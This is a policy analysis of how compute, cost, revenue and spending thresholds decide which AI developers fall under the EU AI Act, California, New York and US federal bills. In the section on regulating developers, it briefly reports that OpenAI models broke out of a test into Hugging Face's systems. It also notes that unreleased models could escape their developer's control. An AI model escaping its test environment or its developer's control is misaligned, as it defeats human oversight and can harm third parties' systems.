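The AI Act lets the Commission itself designate a model if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with "high impact capabilities". Heim and Koessler list some of the criteria, including the model's size, data quality, capabilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

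*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that a company could use distillation to train a student model nearly as capable as its teacher with less than 10^25 FLOP. The rules might still apply, because benchmarks and other technical tools can also show high-impact capabilities.

The Commission is not publicly known to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP. Any designation should eventually appear in the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish. Designating such a model also depends on someone noticing it, since its operation count would not flag it.

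The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities further limits the Commission's power to designate models. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that rises as the best models improve. On that reading, the Commission could have designated R1 in January 2025, when R1 performed about as well as one of the best models available. It would have a weaker case for designating a small model that reaches the same level in 2027, even if that model could do serious harm.

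## Do dollar and revenue tests keep the rules on large developers?

US legislators have tried two kinds of money test alongside the operation count. A cost test exempts a model if the compute used to train it cost less than a set sum. A revenue test applies the heavier duties only to developers with high revenue. When compute gets cheap, a cost test automatically raises the threshold for every developer, so it exempts cheap training runs by the world's richest companies as well as by startups. A revenue test is better at keeping the heavier duties on large companies, but it misses well-funded labs that have nothing to sell yet.

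### SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

The best-known cost test was in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As the bill stood that June, it covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Developers would calculate the cost themselves from the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training.

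The committee presented the $100 million threshold as a safeguard for startups. From 2027, a new state body could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amount. The version the legislature passed would also have raised the dollar amount each year in line with consumer prices.

Under the June version, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have had a covered model of its own, whatever the fine-tuning cost. On Clark's assumptions, that much fine-tuning costs about $10 million when an H100 rents for $1 an hour. In a glut, a company could therefore have come under the bill for a tenth of what the original developer had to spend. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, so cheaper compute would also have lowered the maximum for a given model.

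New York's first RAISE Act used the same two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, to define a frontier model. According to the text from the New York State Senate, it also covered any model that a developer produced by distilling such a model. The duties fell on "large developers", which Cooley describes as companies that had spent over $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on at least one frontier model. A frontier model that wasn't distilled had already cost $100 million by definition, so the $5 million figure could matter only for distilled models.

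In practice, the distillation rule would therefore mostly have reached companies that were already large developers. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have met the $5 million test but fallen far short of $100 million in total. The March 2026 amendments removed the rule and both dollar thresholds.

### How the threshold moves when rents change

Under a joint test, a model is covered only if it meets both conditions, so the smallest covered run is the larger of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million buys. On Clark's assumptions, an H100 performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour.

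| H100 rent per hour | FLOP that $100 million buys | Smallest covered run |
|---|---|---|
| $3.28 (7 September 2026) | 8.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.88 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $2.74 (October 2026) | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| $1.70 (typical one-year contract, October 2025) | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^26 |

The cost test affects the threshold only when rent is below $2.88 an hour, and in that range halving the rent doubles the threshold. At higher rents, the operation count alone sets it. One-year contracts cost $2.50 to $3.10 an hour in early 2024, so the two conditions were almost equivalent when California's legislators were considering them. If the bill had become law, the threshold would have risen to about 1.7 × 10^26 operations by October 2025 and fallen most of the way back a year later.

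The dollar test protects small developers, as its supporters wanted, because a $5 million run doesn't bring anyone under the rule, however cheap chips become. Adjusting the sum for inflation further raises the amount of compute needed to reach it, because consumer prices can rise while the price of an operation falls. After five years of 3% inflation, the sum would be $116 million, which buys 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP at $1 an hour and 6.7 × 10^26 at $0.50.

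The drawback is that larger and larger models fall outside the rules. At $1 an hour, a developer could train a model with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for $87 million and have no obligations under them. That is about 12 times the estimated training compute of the original GPT-4, and better methods would make the new model even more capable. As Heim and Koessler point out, a fall in chip prices doesn't make such a model any safer.

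A cost test also prevents the regulator from correcting for algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and cost $5.6 million by DeepSeek's account. If California's new state body had lowered the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP to cover models like V3, V3 would still have been exempt because it cost far less than $100 million.

### Whose price, and whose efficiency?

The phrase "average market price" in SB 1047 is ambiguous. In October 2026, 10^26 FLOP on H100s cost $95 million at the rental rates customers paid and $123 million at the rates providers advertised. A developer could have justified either figure as a reasonable assessment, but only the higher one would have brought its model under the bill.

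Whether a dollar test covers a model also depends on when it was trained. In March 2026, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $59 million on H100s and $36 million on B200s. By 28 November, it cost $102 million on H100s and $147 million on B200s. Two companies could have trained identical models eight months apart, and only the later one would have been covered. Fixing the price at the start of training at least lets a developer know, before it spends the money, whether it will be covered.

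A skilled team also gets more operations for its $100 million. At $1 an hour, a developer with Clark's 40% utilisation would reach the cost threshold at 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, while one that trained at the speed of DeepSeek-V3 would reach it at about 1.2 × 10^26. The cost test would therefore let the more efficient developer use more than twice as much compute before the rules applied. That is hard to defend if models trained with more compute are more dangerous, and efficient teams are not the ones that most need relief from paperwork.

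These problems probably matter less than they seem to for the largest runs, which are well past either threshold. But they would matter a great deal for developers near a threshold, the ones a cost test is supposed to help.

### Revenue tests in California and New York

In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53's definition of a "large developer" to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". By the time of the committee's September 2025 analysis, the figure had risen to $500 million as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. New York copied the $500 million figure in its amended RAISE Act.

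The test counts gross revenue for the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid it by training models in a small subsidiary. A developer below $500 million has only the lighter duties of publishing transparency reports and reporting serious incidents.

This rule works much better than a cost test when a glut makes compute cheap, because revenue isn't directly tied to the price of compute. If the rent for an H100 fell to $0.50 an hour, a startup could train a model with 10^26 FLOP for $17 million and would have only the lighter duties. A company with billions in revenue would have the full set for a run that cost the same.

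The revenue test probably changes little at present. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, nearly every developer training at this scale has either more than $500 million in revenue or very little. Brookings reports a concern about the "regulatory cliff" that thresholds create. A company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million takes on several new duties at once, but it has the money to carry them out.

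Cooley notes that New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research and that California has no comparable exemption. Few universities could spend $95 million on one training run today, but some could spend $17 million. A private university in California that did so would become a frontier developer, and it might also be a large frontier developer if its income counts as gross revenue.

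The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk models. If rents fell to $1 per GPU-hour, a startup could reach 10^25 FLOP for $3.5 million. It would then be presumed to have a systemic-risk model and would have the same duties as Google unless it could rebut the presumption.

### The company with billions to spend and no sales

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford to train. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised more than $3 billion, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, but has no product to earn revenue from. About 3% of that money would pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP at October's H100 rent, though nobody outside the company knows whether it has done one.

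Under SB 53, a company like this would be a frontier developer but not a large one. If it didn't release its models, it wouldn't have to publish transparency reports, so its main duty would be to report incidents. It also wouldn't have to publish a risk framework, even though a state might most want to see one in this case, since an unreleased model can still escape its developer's control or be stolen.

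DeepSeek is a less extreme example. It had revenue of 475 million yuan (about $65 million) in the first seven months of 2026, and spent about $1.5 billion on AI infrastructure. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, its own revenue would be well below the $500 million line. The income of the hedge fund High-Flyer would also count if the two companies are affiliates under the law.

Fast-growing companies also escape the large-developer rules for a while. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue rises sharply in January would not count as "large" until the following January. AI companies can grow a lot in that time. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, nearly tripled in about a quarter.

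An early federal draft would have widened the gap. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act for discussion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft applied a revenue threshold even to ordinary "frontier developers". That threshold was $50 million, so a lab with no sales could have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without any duties under the frontier rules.

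### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of that draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its definitions remove the revenue floor for the lightest duties and add a spending test for the heavier ones.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency and incident reports |
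| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

All three tiers require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Affiliates count, and a developer's status can change on the first day of any month, which removes most of the delay in the state laws. The spending test covers money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it.

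*Congress moves at tech pace*, another Canary Institute post, welcomes this as a fix for the "Ilya loophole". The fix is only partial, because a developer must meet both conditions to count as large. A lab with $3 billion of spending and no revenue would still be in the lowest tier. But the bill would cover a company like DeepSeek if it trained a large enough model and at least $1 billion of its spending counted as development rather than the cost of serving users.

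The spending test also depends somewhat on the price of compute. A developer that spent its whole $1 billion on H100 time could buy about 10^27 FLOP at October's rent and nearly 6 × 10^27 at $0.50 an hour, so in a glut the middle tier would start at a larger amount of compute. The effect is weaker than under SB 1047 because staff pay and other costs count towards the total and wouldn't fall with rents.

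The table below applies each rule to four hypothetical developers. Each has spent $69 million to train a single model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at $1 per chip-hour.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: $20 million yearly revenue, $150 million AI spending over three years | Exempt | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Lab: no revenue, $3 billion AI spending | Exempt | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
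| Growing firm: $110 million yearly revenue, $1.5 billion AI spending | Exempt | Lighter duties | Large |
| Technology giant: $20 billion yearly revenue, $15 billion AI spending | Exempt | Heavier duties | Very large |

SB 1047's cost test doesn't distinguish the startup from the giant, because both paid the same for the training run. The other two rules do, but under either one the lab without revenue would face at most the lighter duties. In the EU, all four models would be presumed to carry systemic risk.

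Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies. The small size of this tier limits the bill's strongest power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Only the outside organisations that assess the top tier would have to alert the Secretary to such a risk within 72 hours. Smaller developers would report their own incidents, and no one would have to pass those reports on to the Secretary.

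### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills now compete with it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares what each would let the government do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

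Their sponsors have been less specific about who would be covered. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs" but gives no figure in operations or dollars. Schiff's announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

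The choice of threshold matters more for these bills than for SB 53 because their duties are heavier. A startup that crossed 10^26 FLOP during a compute glut could probably manage a transparency report, but waiting for a licence or hosting government evaluators might cost it more than the $17 million to $35 million it had paid for compute. If either bill set its threshold only in operations, falling compute rental prices would extend its heaviest duties to small companies. A high revenue or spending test would prevent that, but it would also let a small developer release a dangerous model without a licence or evaluation.

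### Sacks and the 10^25 line

The argument over small developers became public in October 2026, while a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the bill in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

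Safety advocates objected from the other direction. They called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported that month.

Sacks is right about the direction of change, because falling compute rental prices would let many more startups afford a 10^25 FLOP training run. A 10^25 threshold would also be a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is a much stronger claim. Only seven of the 13 developers documented as having trained models above 10^25 FLOP are American, and most AI startups build on other companies' models. Cheap compute would bring in more developers, but a startup would still need a reason to train its own model when good ones are free.

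Whether a compute threshold covers startups that adapt existing models depends on how the bill counts operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so any modified version would exceed a 10^25 threshold if the count included Meta's original training. A company could then cross the threshold by spending a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning, which would strongly support Sacks's argument.

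California's law seems to avoid the problem. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A startup that only fine-tunes Llama has used very little. If a federal bill had the same wording, a 10^25 threshold would cover companies that train large models but not the far larger number that customise them. A revenue or spending test for the heavier duties would answer most of the remaining objection.

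Both sides have money at stake. Sacks invests in startups. The rules would cover Anthropic with a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26, so the lower one would cost it nothing extra while burdening smaller competitors.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Revenue and spending tests already partly shift regulation from models to companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for going further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They proposed regulating companies based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research and development, regardless of the training compute of any particular model.

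The argument is strongest for risks that aren't specific to one model. A company protects all its models with the same security staff, and it may use unreleased systems for months before customers see them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* recounts that one of them was an unreleased model more capable than OpenAI's flagship. A duty that begins with a model's release would not yet have applied to it.

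A company-wide rule would also work better when training methods change. If OpenAI improves a model through more reinforcement learning rather than a larger pre-training run, its operation count may hardly change, but its research budget will still show that it is a frontier developer. The rule would also exempt a startup that crossed 10^26 FLOP during a compute glut, since its budget would be small compared with a frontier developer's.

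Dollar and revenue tests would exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and better methods make such a company more likely every year. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises a version of this concern about the FRONTIER Act and recommends requiring every developer above the compute threshold to register, whatever its size. It also recommends replacing the regulator's power to raise the threshold with a power to lower it.

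Spending is also harder to check than compute. A cloud provider's records can confirm the size of a training run, but not how much of a company's payroll went to developing AI. Private companies don't usually publish those figures, and a developer spending close to $1 billion would have some freedom to choose which costs to count.

Compute thresholds and spending tests work better together. Heim and Koessler argued for compute because it can trigger duties before a training run begins, and that advantage is greatest when the regulator has never heard of the developer. A law could require every developer above a compute threshold to register and report incidents, and use spending to decide which developers must pay for audits and outside assessors. The FRONTIER Act's tiers come close to this. The bill would only have to expand its definition of a large developer to include those with high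 spending but no revenue.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 placed duties on compute providers as well as developers. Anyone operating a large cluster would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and assess whether they intended to train one. This would have been another way to find newcomers, but later state laws dropped it.

But the definition of a large cluster would have needed revising. It required a maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, about 50,000 H100s at Clark's FP8 speed, but a developer can reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with 16,000 H100s.

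## Who can change the thresholds, and have they done so?

The European Commission can itself change the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Act requires it to do so when technology makes a change necessary. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the 10^26 threshold, and the legislature decides. By early December 2026, neither threshold had changed.

| Threshold | Who can change it | How | Changes so far |
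|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | None |
| California, 10^26 | Legislature | Bill, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | None; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, 10^26 | Legislature | Bill | Number unchanged; dollar tests dropped in March 2026 |
| Illinois, 10^26 | Legislature | Bill | None |

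### The European Commission's power

Under Article 51(3), as published by the European Commission, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including advances in algorithms and hardware efficiency. It does this through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power granted in an EU law, without a new law being passed. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could rely more on capability tests and leave the threshold unchanged.

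Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

Parliament and the Council can each block the act but can't rewrite it. Either can also take the power away from the Commission. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

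This is fast by EU standards, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law. But frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it would more than double during a six-month objection period.

The law firm Pinsent Masons calls the Commission's power to change the thresholds a statutory duty. But the duty has no deadline, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary, so a government would find it hard to force one.

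"State of the art" is also hard to turn into a number. If the Commission had raised the threshold fivefold a year since 2023, when EU negotiators settled on 10^25, it would now be about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than twice the largest public estimate for a training run, 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, so every model with a known operation count would have fallen below the threshold.

### Three years at 10^25

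*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision and wanted a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had one, so they presumably wanted it to be clearer or easier to use.

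The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how they apply the Act. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. But Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had asked for one.

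A higher threshold would have helped France more directly than Germany. Mistral, a French company, is the only EU developer among the 13 documented above 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have put Mistral and most of the other documented developers below it, except any with undisclosed models above that level.

Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in June 2026. It was presented as simplification, but *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real. The consolidated text of 27 July includes the amendments and still has the 10^25 threshold.

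Since then, the Commission has worked on enforcement. Its information requests of 24 August covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

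The AI Board has met twice since the summer, and neither published account mentions the threshold. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) lists enforcement priorities, recent incidents and transparency duties among the topics of the September meeting. *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European Commission, 2026) reports that members discussed AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November. The Commission has not announced a revision to the threshold, but officials could be working on one that these short accounts leave out. The next meeting is likely to be in early March 2027.

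Some campaigners now give priority to making sure the EU can verify claims about compute use. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders calling for this, from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A new threshold would do little good if developers could misreport whether they had crossed it.

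### How a provider can contest its classification

Even if the Commission doesn't change the threshold, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue under Article 52 that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. According to a recital cited by Pinsent Masons, developers allocate compute well in advance, so they should know before training ends. The provider can submit arguments against the classification with the notification, but they must concern the model's capabilities. It isn't enough to show that the provider is a small company or that the training run was cheap. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification.

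Rebuttal should get easier for older designs as the most advanced models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2027 will probably be far behind them. In principle, rebuttals could therefore exempt many of the models that the threshold shouldn't cover, even if the threshold doesn't change.

Individual exemptions would be a slow way to release models from the duties, whereas a higher threshold would release every model below it at once. Each provider has to prove its own case, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected few to succeed. A startup that reached the threshold cheaply in a compute glut would have to pay for evaluations and legal advice to seek an exemption, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to judge the same kind of argument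 many times.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and report to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department's page on the law, the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, reproduces the instructions. The department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions:

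- "frontier model", so that it covers models at the frontier of AI development;
- "frontier developer", so that it covers developers who are themselves at the frontier;
- "large frontier developer", so that it covers well-resourced ones.

The department must also consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026.

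If a federal law adopts its own definition, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. Congress could therefore affect California's threshold without overriding the state law. The FRONTIER Act would be a reason to keep the threshold at 10^26, and the draft that Anthropic circulated in October, which reportedly uses 10^25, would be a reason to lower it.

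Commentators disagree about which problem the review is meant to solve. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents it as a response to over-inclusion, or "scope creep", as better computing technology and continued investment take more models past 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) presents it as a response to under-inclusion, since efficiency gains could allow developers to train riskier models below the threshold. Its example is DeepSeek's models, which were below 10^26 but which US government tests found far easier to hijack or jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar American models.

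The statute's wording fits Orrick's reading better. The department's task is to keep the definition focused on frontier models, which will usually mean raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. It is not instructed to keep covering all models above a fixed level of capability. In the findings that AGORA reproduces, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous, but expects to address them through additional legislation.

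The threshold will stay at 10^26 FLOP until the legislature passes a bill to change it, whatever the department recommends. SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. If lawmakers acted on the first report at a similar pace, a new threshold would apply from January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds majority. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to a third each year, by January 2028 a developer could use 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at the time of the report.

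### How the review became advisory

California's lawmakers twice considered letting officials change the definitions. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, and a board would have had to approve the regulations.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists removing that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The yearly report replaced it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

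The review produces a report that lawmakers are free to ignore, although a public recommendation makes it harder for them to overlook an outdated threshold. Lawfare describes the review as a feedback loop that lets the rules adapt promptly, which seems too generous.

### The advice California received in November 2026

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Singer and colleagues warn that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they respond to new risks too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait. They propose letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' claims and gather evidence for later rules.

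The study's summary recommends stronger evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and preparation for AI that automates AI research. It doesn't propose a new compute threshold. Its general argument supports reviewing the threshold as evidence comes in, but gives the Department of Technology little help in choosing between, say, 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 operations.

Eight days later, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for much stronger rules (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

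These proposals would make the definitions matter more. Today, a developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP but has little revenue faces only the lighter duties, so covering it unnecessarily does little harm. Mandatory testing at every stage would cost a small company much more. The announcement describes the baseline standards as applying to all AI companies, so it is unclear how far coverage would still depend on the 10^26 threshold.

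### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes, so their legislatures can change it by passing a bill. New York amended its act in March 2026, only three months after the governor signed it, which shows that a legislature can move quickly, but the amendments kept the threshold at 10^26 operations.

If California alone raised its threshold, a developer could be exempt there but still have duties in New York and Illinois, so the change would bring little relief to companies that operate nationally. Lowering one state's threshold would have a larger effect, because a developer would have to comply even if only that state covered it.

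### Should officials have discretion?

The argument for giving officials discretion is that a fixed threshold goes out of date. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the report that led to SB 53, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete because of cheaper compute, better algorithms and distillation. Officials can consider which of these has changed, which matters because cheaper chips and better algorithms can justify moving a threshold in opposite directions.

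The Commission also gets information from providers outside the notifications it receives. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office has held technical discussions with providers since 2025, so it should know roughly how many models a new threshold would cover.

The Commission has been able to change the EU's threshold since 2024 but has not done so, despite requests from governments and experts. Developers therefore still face the original threshold, but they also have to allow for a possible change. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes a related complaint about California's law. It expects the law to need repeated updates, even though it assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, a slower rate than most of the estimates given earlier.

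Officials who can change the thresholds can also be lobbied to do so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help local companies, which has little to do with whether models above 10^25 FLOP are dangerous. But legislatures face the same pressure, as the changes to SB 53 show, so taking the decision away from officials would move the lobbying to legislatures.

Bertuzzi identifies a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability, which is more serious when a regulator lowers a threshold. Few would object to short notice of a higher threshold, since it releases developers from duties, but a lower one could cover a model that its developer had deliberately kept below the old threshold. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, so a new EU threshold of 5 × 10^24 would clearly cover it. A regulator could reduce the problem by applying a lower threshold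 only to training runs that start after a set date, but it would then not cover models already on the market.

Changing the threshold quickly can also be a mistake, especially in response to the price of compute. In October 2025, the typical one-year rent for an H100 was 44% lower than in early 2023. To keep the cost of reaching the threshold at its 2023 level of about $10.6 million, the Commission would have had to raise the threshold to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have exempted some larger models. A year later, rents had mostly recovered, and reaching the higher threshold would have cost about $17 million.

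## What rule could a threshold follow instead of a fixed number?

A legislature could put a formula in the law instead of a number, much as governments index pensions to consumer prices. The threshold would then move without a vote or an official decision. That would avoid delays like the one Bertuzzi describes in the EU. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators adjust the result, because a formula can't reflect new evidence about which models are dangerous.

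The possible formulas would produce very different thresholds as the market changes. If H100 rents fell by three quarters, from $2.74 an hour in October 2026 to about $0.69, the cost of reaching the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall from $9.5 million to $2.4 million. If rents stayed the same but the largest training run grew tenfold, from the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 to 5 × 10^27, the EU threshold would be 0.2% of the largest run instead of 2%.

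### A tenth of the largest run

Kumar and Manning describe a "frontier-connected" threshold. At the start of a three-month period, the regulator identifies the largest model in existence. Developers then have extra reporting or transparency duties for any model they train during that period with at least a tenth as much compute as that model. Heim and Koessler mention a narrower version, which would cover only models trained with at least as much compute as the largest run so far.

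If the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Grok 4's, it would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $48 million at October's rental prices. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would be above the threshold. The original GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would be below it, although both exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The main advantage is a steadier workload for the regulator. Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models a year would fall within various distances of the largest run:

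| Smallest run covered | Median forecast per year, 2025–2028 | 90% intervals across those years |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of the largest | 6–8 | 2–17 |
| A tenth of the largest | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| About a thirtieth of the largest | 20–24 | 11–55 |

The medians barely change from year to year, while the forecast number of new models above 10^25 FLOP more than doubles over the same period. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) repeats the point that linking thresholds to the largest runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. The forecast also fits Erben and colleagues' recommendation that compute thresholds aim to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

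This stability comes partly from Kumar and Manning's method, which divides each year's training compute among model sizes in similar proportions. Real counts have varied more. From 2020 to 2023, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11, so the regulator's workload could more than double in a year.

Secrecy about the size of training runs is a bigger problem. If the largest run has followed Epoch AI's growth trend, it is now about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a threshold set at a tenth of that should be 3 × 10^26, six times the figure based on Grok 4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that two models will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, which would put the threshold above 10^26. A regulator that receives confidential notifications might know the true figure, but if it published the threshold, anyone could multiply by ten to get the size of the largest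 run.

Erben and colleagues add that developers would find it hard to plan, since a competitor's training run could change their legal position. A leading lab could also time its disclosures to influence the threshold. For example, it could announce a huge run to free smaller models, including its own, from the rules. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend in frontier training compute instead of a single run, which would make it harder to manipulate.

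A fall in rents would cut the cost of reaching this threshold to $12 million. The threshold would stay at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, at least until developers used the cheaper compute for larger runs. If the largest run grew tenfold, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a new model the size of GPT-5 would be exempt even though it would be no less capable. Kumar and Manning accept that the case for their rule depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

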